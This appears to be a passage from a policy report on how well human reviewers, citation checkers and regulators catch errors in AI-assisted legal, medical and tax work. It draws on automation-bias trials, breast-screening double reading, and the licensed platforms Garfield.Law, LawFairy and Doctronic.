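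For small firms, the most relevant evidence concerns peer review. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) used records from an insurer of local and regional audit firms and found that poor peer review results helped to predict malpractice claims and allegations. Outside reviewers can therefore identify weak firms, at least to some extent. The study does not show that peer review improves firms, because it did not compare reviewed firms with similar firms that were not reviewed. Firms with poor results may also have taken on riskier clients, who are more likely to sue whatever the quality of the audit.

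### Nurse practitioners without a supervising doctor

Medicine has the strongest research designs. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, allowed its nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, compared nurse practitioners with doctors across 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

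The departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients than they gave doctors, which would have biased a simple comparison in the nurse practitioners' favour. Their patients stayed 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for doctors' patients, and 0.8% later had a hospital stay that good care might have prevented, compared with 1.4%. Chan and Chen avoided this bias by using staff rotas, which the departments set months in advance. A patient who arrived on a day with more nurse practitioners on duty was more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

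On this fairer comparison, nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, cost 7% more per visit and raised preventable hospital stays within 30 days by 20%. Such stays are rare, so the increase is about two or three per 1,000 patients. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths, although their margin of error allows for roughly one extra death per 1,000. The AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* praises the method as an advance on the simple correlations in most earlier work. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the result, but the praise seems deserved.

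The study did not measure the effect of supervision. Nobody supervised either group, and doctors have about twice as many years of training as nurse practitioners. Some of the gaps narrowed among clinicians who had treated more patients, which suggests that training and experience explain at least part of the differences. To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers would have to compare the same nurse practitioners with and without it, but all of the visits in the study took place after the rule changed.

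One of Chan and Chen's checks bears more directly on supervision. The departments had to have at least one doctor on duty at all times, so a nurse practitioner could always ask for help. Yet the nurse practitioners' patients did no better when the doctors on duty were more skilled. It seems that having a skilled colleague nearby does not help much if that colleague is not required to review the work. This evidence is only suggestive, because the check compared more skilled doctors with less skilled ones, rather than comparing shifts with and without a doctor.

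Studies of primary care mostly find no harm. Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to doctors or to nurse practitioners with the same authority, and found the patients' health about the same after six months. Chan and Chen note that trials of this kind often involved only a handful of clinicians and were too small or too short to rule out a modest difference. They also cite Currie and Zhang (2025), who found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the Veterans Health Administration's primary care may do no worse than doctors. Most of those clinicians were still working under supervision, which may explain the better result. Another possible explanation is that primary care is easier to get right than emergency medicine, since the gaps Chan and Chen found in cost and length of stay were smaller for simpler cases.

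Changes in state law are a better test because they alter the supervision requirement while the profession stays the same. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that where states relaxed restrictions on nurse practitioners, a routine child check-up cost 3% to 16% less, with no detectable change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Chan and Chen describe the wider literature as mixed, though some studies find better access to care and even better quality. However, infant mortality and malpractice premiums are crude measures of whether a nurse practitioner missed something. Many supervising doctors may also have reviewed very little before the law changed, so dropping the requirement may have mostly reduced paperwork.

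Together, the medical studies give little reason to think that compulsory supervision improved routine care much. They provide less evidence about difficult cases, where a second opinion should matter most.

### What carries over to AI-produced work

The older studies measured review when people wrote every draft, which limited how much there was to read. Suppose juniors produce ten documents a week and a partner has five hours to review them, enough for half an hour each. If AI helps the juniors produce 40, the partner can give that half hour to only a quarter of them or spend seven and a half minutes on each. A firm that was safer than a solo practitioner in 2010 may lose that advantage unless it adds reviewers when it adopts AI.

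Reviewers have also learned to look hardest at difficult work and inexperienced authors. Emergency departments did something similar when they sent simpler cases to nurse practitioners. This approach is less useful with AI, which can invent a legal authority in a routine document, as Pinsent Masons discovered. Junior lawyers misread cases and miss deadlines, but they very rarely invent a judgment with a plausible name and page number, so even a partner with decades of experience may not have learned to look for that error.

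DeAngelo's argument depends on somebody eventually exposing the bad work, so it should apply better to court filings than to private advice or tax returns. A large firm has more to lose from an AI error than a solo practitioner, but only if the client finds out.

The result from New South Wales may transfer best, because a checklist does not depend on who or what wrote the draft. A regulator could add AI to the ten areas and ask each practice who looks up its citations. Self-assessment would still rely on honest answers. To judge the result, the regulator would have to check a sample of the practices' filings rather than count complaints, since most clients will never look up a citation.

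Averages can also mislead clients about an individual practitioner. Chan and Chen estimated that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor in up to 38% of pairs, despite the large difference in training. Lawyers and accountants probably vary a good deal too. A solo practitioner who checks every cited case may well be safer than a large firm whose partners review only for style, but clients usually can't tell which they have hired.

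## Experiments on people checking AI work

Experiments, unlike court cases, let researchers count the errors that reviewers catch, because the researchers plant the errors or know the right answers in advance. Many test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Most of the good ones involve doctors, and a few involve law students. Trials with practising lawyers or auditors as reviewers are hard to find.

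### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

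Those suggestions were only a category on a scale. A language model also gives reasons, and a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors notice when its advice is wrong. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the AI. Doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

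All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course was five times as long as the training that judges ordered for Webb and Cervantes, but it did not fully protect the doctors from AI errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use AI advice that comes with sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

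In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. But the result is relevant to law because a legal brief consists largely of claims with citations attached, and the doctors in this study were misled even though they had looked at the sources.

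Some trials find much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Of the 13 studies it reviewed that were relevant to automation bias, nine found it, but five of those nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Three studies that gave experts tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none also gave experts familiar tasks.

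The doctors in Pakistan were diagnosing fictitious patients, so their results may overstate the problem in a clinic, but Dratsch's radiologists were doing something very close to their normal job. Professionals caught most errors in some trials and accepted most errors in others, so the trials do not support a single catch rate.

Whether doctors see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested each order on a different group of doctors. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone. Human review therefore added little measurable accuracy in this trial, perhaps because doctors rejected some good advice along with the bad.

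### Law students, and a task close to accounting

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to work with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources before answering), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. The AI tools raised productivity significantly in five of six tasks. Students using Vincent AI introduced no more hallucinations than students without AI, whereas o1-preview did introduce new ones, according to AI World (2026). The result is encouraging for retrieval tools, but the researchers counted errors in finished work, after students could check it, so it does not show whether Vincent AI made fewer errors or students caught more of them.

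A later trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to testing how well people review AI work. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some students with strong memos accepted changes that made their work worse, even though they knew the problem well and had already written a better version themselves.

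According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students had 20 minutes for the revision, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under tight time limits or when mentally tired. The advice is sensible, but the trial did not test it, because every student had the same 20 minutes. Trials that vary the time allowed for checking are hard to find, which is unfortunate because busy partners have little time to check.

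Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, found a similar weakness in an observational study he describes in the Australian magazine LSJ. He trained his students to verify AI output and then examined 28 of their assignments. Invented sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for something it did not support. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine in ten cars from urban areas, but in the source this figure applied only to shared vehicles combined with high-capacity public transport.

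Alimardani himself missed several such errors at first, and found them only by spending several hours on each assignment and comparing every claim with its source. He was an expert reader who already suspected AI use, so a partner who skims a brief for 15 minutes is unlikely to do better. He suggests that students start out cautious and become less careful as they read more polished text, which he calls "verification drift". The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether this is why the students missed errors.

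Seeing AI make mistakes might lead people to check its work more often. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students who were already careful may also have noticed more fabrications.

The large experiment closest to accounting is *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when correcting it took extra effort, and their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than their age or other demographic traits did. The participants were not auditors, who are trained and can lose their licences. A firm could still act on the finding at little expense by making it as easy for staff to reject an AI figure as to approve it.

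### A second human reader

A direct test of firm review would give one professional an AI draft, have a colleague review the result, and randomly vary whether the colleague knows that AI wrote the draft. No such trial in law or accounting seems to be public. The closest equivalent comes from breast screening, where two people commonly read each mammogram.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI program read each case first and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each read every case with the marks visible and made their own final decision. The researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was human or AI, and whether to reveal which it was.

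Across 1,760 readings of single breasts, the first readers missed a cancer 52 times. The second readers found 20 of those (38%) but dismissed 13 cancers that the first readers had correctly marked, so the number missed fell only from 52 to 45. They were much better at removing false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256.

In this study, a radiologist reading alone found about 84% of cancers. At that rate, the second readers would have found about 44 of the 52 cancers that the first readers missed. Some of the shortfall must be because cancers that one expert misses tend to be small or faint. Some may come from seeing the first reader's marks, which can draw attention away from the rest of the image. The study had no second readers who worked without the marks, so it cannot separate the two effects.

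Telling second readers who had read the case first helped them correct errors, which they did in 19.1% of cases when told and 13.6% when not. Both figures appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to correct. They also seem to combine human and AI first readers, so they do not isolate the effect of knowing that AI was involved. After allowing for whether the first reader was right, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when the first reader was AI. Most of that advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms.

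This is one reason to tell colleagues about AI use, which Lawyer A in *Cork v Smith* did not do. The study used four second readers at a single centre and had an unusually high share of cancers, and one of its authors works for the company that makes the program. The radiologists had also read a summary of the program's common mistakes, and a partner reviewing a brief rarely has such a summary.

### How much a second reader is worth

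A simple model shows what these results imply for a law firm. Suppose a share *e* of the citations in AI drafts are false, the author catches a share *c1* of those, and a second reader would catch a share *c2*. For a solo practitioner, the share of citations that are false and uncaught is *e*(1 − *c1*). For a firm with a second reader, it is *e*(1 − *c1*)(1 − *c2*) if the two readers err independently.

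The right value of *e* depends heavily on the tool and the question. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* cites early tests in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Newer rates are mostly lower, such as GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate of false citations. But *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports rates of confident error of up to 31.7% when models answered questions about recent changes to Indian statutes. These tests measured different things, so their results do not show a trend.

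Suppose *e* is 6%, each reader catches 80% of false citations, and a practice files 100 briefs with 20 citations each. The drafts contain 120 false citations. A solo practitioner files 24 of them, and a firm with two independent readers files about five.

Independence is a generous assumption, because some errors are harder for every reader to catch. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and every reader catches them, while the other half are convincing and each reader catches only 60%. Each reader working alone would still catch 80% of all errors. But the 24 errors that get past the author are now all convincing, so the second reader catches only 60% of them and leaves about ten. The firm files about twice as many false citations as it would if the readers' misses were independent.

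A second reader who trusts the same fluent text as the author catches fewer of the errors the author missed. If the author misses 24 false citations and the second reader catches only 38% of them, as in the breast screening study, about 15 remain. If the second reader never opens a case, as happened in *Cork v Smith*, all 24 remain. *c2* should therefore mean the share of the author's missed errors that the second reader catches, which can be far below the share the same person would catch in a fresh draft. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where human arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not make the same error.

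| Who checks | False citations filed in 100 briefs | In 400 briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Solo practitioner | 24 | 96 |
| Firm, independent readers | 5 | 19 |
| Firm, half of the errors convincing | 10 | 38 |
| Firm, second reader catches 38% of missed errors | 15 | 59 |
| Firm, second reader opens no cases | 24 | 96 |

The last column shows what happens if AI lets the practice file four times as many briefs and everyone checks as well as before. A firm whose second reader catches 38% of missed errors would then file 59 false citations, more than twice as many as a solo practitioner who still filed 100 briefs. A client cares mainly about the risk in one brief, which has not changed, but courts have to deal with the larger total.

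But if an independent second reader had time to check only a quarter of the 400 briefs, the firm would file about 77 false citations. That is 0.19 per brief, compared with 0.24 for the solo practitioner, so the firm would lose most of the benefit of having a colleague. The number of citations per brief may also rise. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

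### Citation checkers as a second reader

A solo practitioner cannot easily hire a colleague to check every brief but can run a citation checker. The simplest kind extracts each citation, looks it up in a database of judgments and compares the names. The software is usefully independent because a database lookup gives the same result however persuasive the brief is.

More elaborate checkers use a language model to do the research. Liu and colleagues built one that keeps a record of every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marks each as correct, false or pending. After each search it updates the record and chooses its next step, such as querying a legal database or reading part of a judgment, up to a limit of 30 steps. With GPT-5 it averaged about 15 steps per excerpt, and more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it had not finished checking when it reached the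 limit.

The table gives the results for five kinds of error. The first two figures come from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the others come from their paper.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | A database lookup | 97.1% |
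| The quotation is inexact | The text of the judgment | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text, and an understanding of it | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | A text with official page numbers | 52.8% |

The blog post gives only 18.2% for wrong page numbers, so that result seems fragile. The 83.2% may also be inflated, because many of the misdescribed cases came from a set of 300 AI-written summaries of which only 42 were correct. A checker that marked nearly everything wrong would have scored well on those.

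Errors in how AI tools describe cases matter because lawyers find them hard to notice. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools about temporary insanity in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not say what the tool had claimed.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether 14 model configurations could tell if a cited text supported the passage citing it, which came from a judgment or a brief. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page number changed, so that the text came from a different part of the same case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in judgments and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, a mistake a hurried partner might also make.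 Such software is therefore less independent of the first reader than a database lookup is.

More capable models did not always do better in Verma's test, though GPT-5.4 improved when it had more time to reason. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap. Some of the planted errors were debatable, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

False alarms are the other drawback. On briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of wrong pages but flagged 14.4% of valid citations. In a brief with 50 citations, one of them wrong, it would raise about seven false alarms and probably catch the real error. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise fewer than three false alarms but would have only a 54% chance of catching the error. A solo practitioner is probably better off with GPT-5.4, because opening the eight or so cases it flags takes much less time than opening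 all 50.

The lawyer also needs access to the cases. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two thirds. A practitioner who relies on free databases will therefore get more false alarms and have more trouble resolving them. The UNC Law Library reports that two paid databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation, so a checker should compare the case names and not treat a working link as proof.

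If checking software caught 83% of the 24 errors that the solo practitioner missed in the model above, about four would remain, roughly as many as in a firm with two independent readers. If the errors were all citations to nonexistent cases, almost none would remain. The estimate assumes that the errors a lawyer misses are no harder than average for the software to catch, which nobody seems to have tested. It also assumes that the lawyer looks into every flag.

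Breast screening gives some reason to doubt that last assumption. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second human reader with Google's AI in a retrospective study of 45,602 British women. Pairs of human readers settled disagreements between the first reader and the AI. The results were no worse than with two human readers, and the number of initial human readings halved. But disagreements more than doubled at one of the two screening centres, and the pairs overruled the AI in the cases of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In many of those cases the AI had marked the wrong part of the image, so the readers had some reason to disagree.

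A lawyer can check a flagged citation far more easily, by opening the case and reading the cited page. The citations that the checker does not flag may be the greater danger. A solo practitioner who stops reading those is just trusting a different program. The cases most central to the argument are worth reading whether or not the software flags them.

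## AI platforms that regulators have licensed, tested or stopped

A platform runs the same software for every customer, so a regulator that tests it once learns something about thousands of pieces of work. Solo practitioners each check AI drafts in their own way, and no regulator could test all of them. But a platform may have only a few licensed people responsible for everything it produces, leaving them little time for each document. Regulators in England, Arizona and Utah have still let some platforms operate. Elsewhere, agencies and private opponents have mostly acted against unlicensed products already on sale.

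### Garfield.Law

In spring 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a customer uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor seems solvent, then drafts a reminder or a formal letter threatening a claim. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system can prepare the claim, answer the defence and assemble the documents for trial.

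The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* describes the safeguards at the firm, Garfield. The system cannot propose case law and takes a step only after the client approves it. The firm watches claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong. Garfield must carry a minimum level of insurance, like every regulated law firm.

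The ban on case law is probably the most useful of these, because it removes the error behind most of the court cases described above without relying on anyone's diligence. It limits little in small debt claims, which usually depend on an invoice and whether the claimant did the work, but a platform for appeals could not operate without case law.

Client approval is a weaker check, because only the firm's lawyers can review whether the system got the law right. Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, told Legal Futures that the client supplies the facts and the system supplies the knowledge of procedure. A client who is a plumber can spot the wrong amount in a letter, but probably not the wrong deadline for the debtor to respond.

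At launch, Young reviewed every document himself and planned to move to checking a sample chosen by risk. A year later, he told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer still checked the documents that language models had helped to create before they went out. But the lawyers rarely changed anything, and he thought having a human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

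He could be right, since a tired reviewer can spoil a correct draft, as some of the Minnesota law students did. But reviewers who have stopped reading carefully would also make few changes. Garfield could find out which by slipping documents with known errors into the queue and counting how many its lawyers catch, but no such test seems to be public.

Garfield's prices will also put pressure on it to limit human review. The firm launched charging £2 for a reminder and £7.50 for a letter before action. If a solicitor's time costs the firm £60 an hour, an invented but modest figure, £2 pays for two minutes of review and leaves nothing for the software.

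Garfield's published results are encouraging but limited. According to the Law Gazette, the firm said that by June 2026 users had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000. It had also won its first trial, in which a freelancer was awarded £7,000 and defeated a counterclaim. A barrister argued the case, so the result mainly reflects Garfield's preparation. The firm has not published how often its documents contain errors, or how many customers or debtors have complained. Debtors receive Garfield's letters without having chosen to use it, and some may pay claims they could have defended.

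### LawFairy and later English firms

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or citizenship. Its founder, Raj Panasar, is a former corporate lawyer who learned to code and wrote the immigration rules into fixed decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that he avoids calling the system AI because people now associate the term with language models. Generative AI helps run the interface but does not determine the legal conclusions.

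Panasar says that he and immigration lawyers tested the system thousands of times, so it needs no ongoing supervision. His argument has some force, because a rule that works in testing will work for everyone with the same facts, whereas a language model may later answer the same question differently. But if Panasar has encoded a rule wrongly, every applicant it affects will get the same wrong answer until somebody notices.

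Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned Thomas that the system may miss an exception that applies to a person's circumstances. Sebastian Jenks of LawFairy answered that the system flags questions of judgement, such as credibility or the right to family life, for human input. This helps only if the system detects the question. A customer who doesn't know that a fact matters may never enter it, whereas an experienced solicitor might ask about it.

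LawFairy launched the service on 2 April with more than 55 immigration and nationality routes, and had more than 70 by November (LawFairy, 2026). *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the first consumer case to end successfully. A Swiss man discovered that his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy's £149 assessment identified the right one. A consultant solicitor then found further unresolved issues and handled the application until it was approved in September.

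In this case, the platform corrected a human professional's mistake, and a human professional dealt with issues that remained after the platform's assessment. However, the account comes from the company, and one success can't establish an error rate. LawFairy's price could cover far more review than Garfield's. At the same £60 an hour, a 20-minute check by a solicitor would cost £20 of the £149, but LawFairy leaves customers to decide whether to pay a lawyer separately.

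Lund also doubts whether complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. A customer of a traditional firm can complain that a solicitor should have noticed something, but a LawFairy customer might have to show that a rule in the software was wrong or that a question in the interface was misleading. The records of each decision should help, if the customer can get them.

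Later English entrants involve lawyers more closely in the work. *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026) describes Conclusive Legal, which calls itself "human first" and launched on 24 November with fixed-price litigation and document reviews. *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that a European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation plans to apply for an English licence next year. Neither firm has had time to produce results in England.

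### Arizona and Utah's schemes for legal services

Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms in January 2021. A company with outside owners can get a licence as an alternative business structure (ABS). It must appoint a compliance lawyer, and the state can discipline the company as well as its lawyers. Arizona has licensed more than 100 of these businesses, most of which are not AI companies. Eudia, one of the AI companies with a licence, launched an AI-assisted law firm there in September 2025 for the legal departments of large companies. Those clients have their own lawyers to check the work, so a clean record at Eudia would be weak evidence that a similar platform is safe for consumers.

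Utah's Supreme Court opened a legal "sandbox" in 2020, where companies could try otherwise prohibited ways of delivering legal services while reporting to a regulator. The regulator looked for three kinds of harm to customers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service. It generally reported well under one harm-related complaint per 1,000 services.

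That figure is reassuring about crude misconduct, but complaints reflect only the harms that customers notice, as in the New South Wales study. Most participants also relied mainly on lawyers or trained non-lawyers, so their complaint rate does not apply to AI. The court later narrowed the scheme to companies that could show they benefited people with little access to legal help, and many participants left. Separate complaint rates for AI-led companies are hard to find in either state.

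### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah also has a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can join with a professional regulator to waive rules temporarily. Its best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The office published the terms, which date from October 2025, as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service started in January 2026.

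A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The roughly 190 permitted drugs include blood thinners and heart medicines, so a mistaken renewal could be serious.

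The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move to the next step. Counting each group separately is a clear improvement, because a system could do well on 250 renewals of common blood pressure tablets and still be poor at judging blood thinners.

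Pharmacists also get a better warning than most reviewers. Doctronic must tell them that AI generated the prescription renewal and give them a direct way to send it to one of its doctors. The partner and senior associate at Pinsent Masons had neither form of help.

#### Who answers for a renewal

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, and in its answers to common questions the state describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Once renewals go out automatically, the named doctor may therefore have little reason to fear for their licence if the AI gets a renewal wrong.

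This makes the doctor's signature a weaker safeguard, but it may be fairer than disciplining someone for a decision they never saw. Responsibility moves to the company. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system. The state says that companies in the programme must buy such cover or insure themselves before they enrol a patient. The October 2025 agreement does not seem to contain an insurance clause, only a general duty to have adequate financial resources. If a small company insures itself, an injured patient's compensation could depend on how much investor money the company has left.

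#### Results so far

Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a 99.2% match between its treatment plans and those of doctors. According to the agreement, the figure came from 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of them. The company's founders co-wrote the study.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended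 it.

The 97% approval rate is biased upward because only the cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, whose opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. For illustration, if a second doctor had also reviewed the 91% that the first doctor approved, and had independently questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals. A fair test would also send a random sample of approved renewals for a second opinion.

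The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer would probably miss it too. The same lack of independence made the second reader less useful in the models of legal review above. Access to the patient's medical record would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require it. A later presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

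Doctors agreed with the AI in 69% of the cases it passed to them and found it too cautious in the other 31%. The state welcomes this caution for now, but the company can adjust the system to approve more. If it does, the count of reviewed cases should restart, because the earlier results would come from a more cautious system.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards would protect typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

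A lack of serious incidents proves little at this scale. If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, that would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.2%, and 1,000 such renewals with a rate as high as about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a service that handled 100,000 renewals would seriously harm about 300 people. Nothing suggests that the real rate is that high, but the first two phases are too small to rule it out. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the early results reflect the AI and its supervisors together.

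#### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot of AI prescription renewals from the news. In a letter this spring, the Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven members asked the state to stop the programme, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The American College of Physicians objected in particular to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time.

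Doctronic replies that doctors often renew routine prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so its questions may be more thorough than ordinary care. That is plausible, and Doctronic should be compared with what doctors actually do, not with what the board thinks they should do. But the pilot has no group of similar patients who renewed in the usual way, so it cannot show whether Doctronic is right.

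The board had a stronger case about procedure, because the state had let a company take over part of a licensed profession's work without consulting the body that licenses it. The office now has a working group with the board and sends new proposals to outside clinicians. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices and some medical software, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

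Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and a public decision on extending it is hard to find. Utah has meanwhile approved AI for harder tasks. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more approvals in October that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

Nolla Health, a newer pilot, is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. Its safeguards are better than Doctronic's were at the start, and few solo doctors have practised under conditions as strict. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The company can apply to relax this only after doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should stop it. The company must report any severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and the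 service then returns to full human review.

### Tax and bookkeeping software

For decades, people have used tax software without having a professional check the return. An American who prepares a return with a consumer program normally signs it, and the IRS pursues the taxpayer if it is wrong. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a man who blamed his software, because the program depends on the information the user enters.

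That reasoning is less convincing when the software reads the documents and selects the deductions. A customer who uploads receipts to an AI service has entered nothing that would explain an invented deduction. But the customer still signs the return, and usually pays the penalty unless the company has promised to cover its own mistakes.

Some companies sell both arrangements. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, offers software for people who file their own returns and a full service in which a tax expert prepares and signs the return. Paid preparers must give an identification number, so the tax authority can connect errors across a preparer's returns. If AI does most of the work in the full service, the expert, much like Garfield's solicitors, has many similar documents to approve at a price that limits the time for each.

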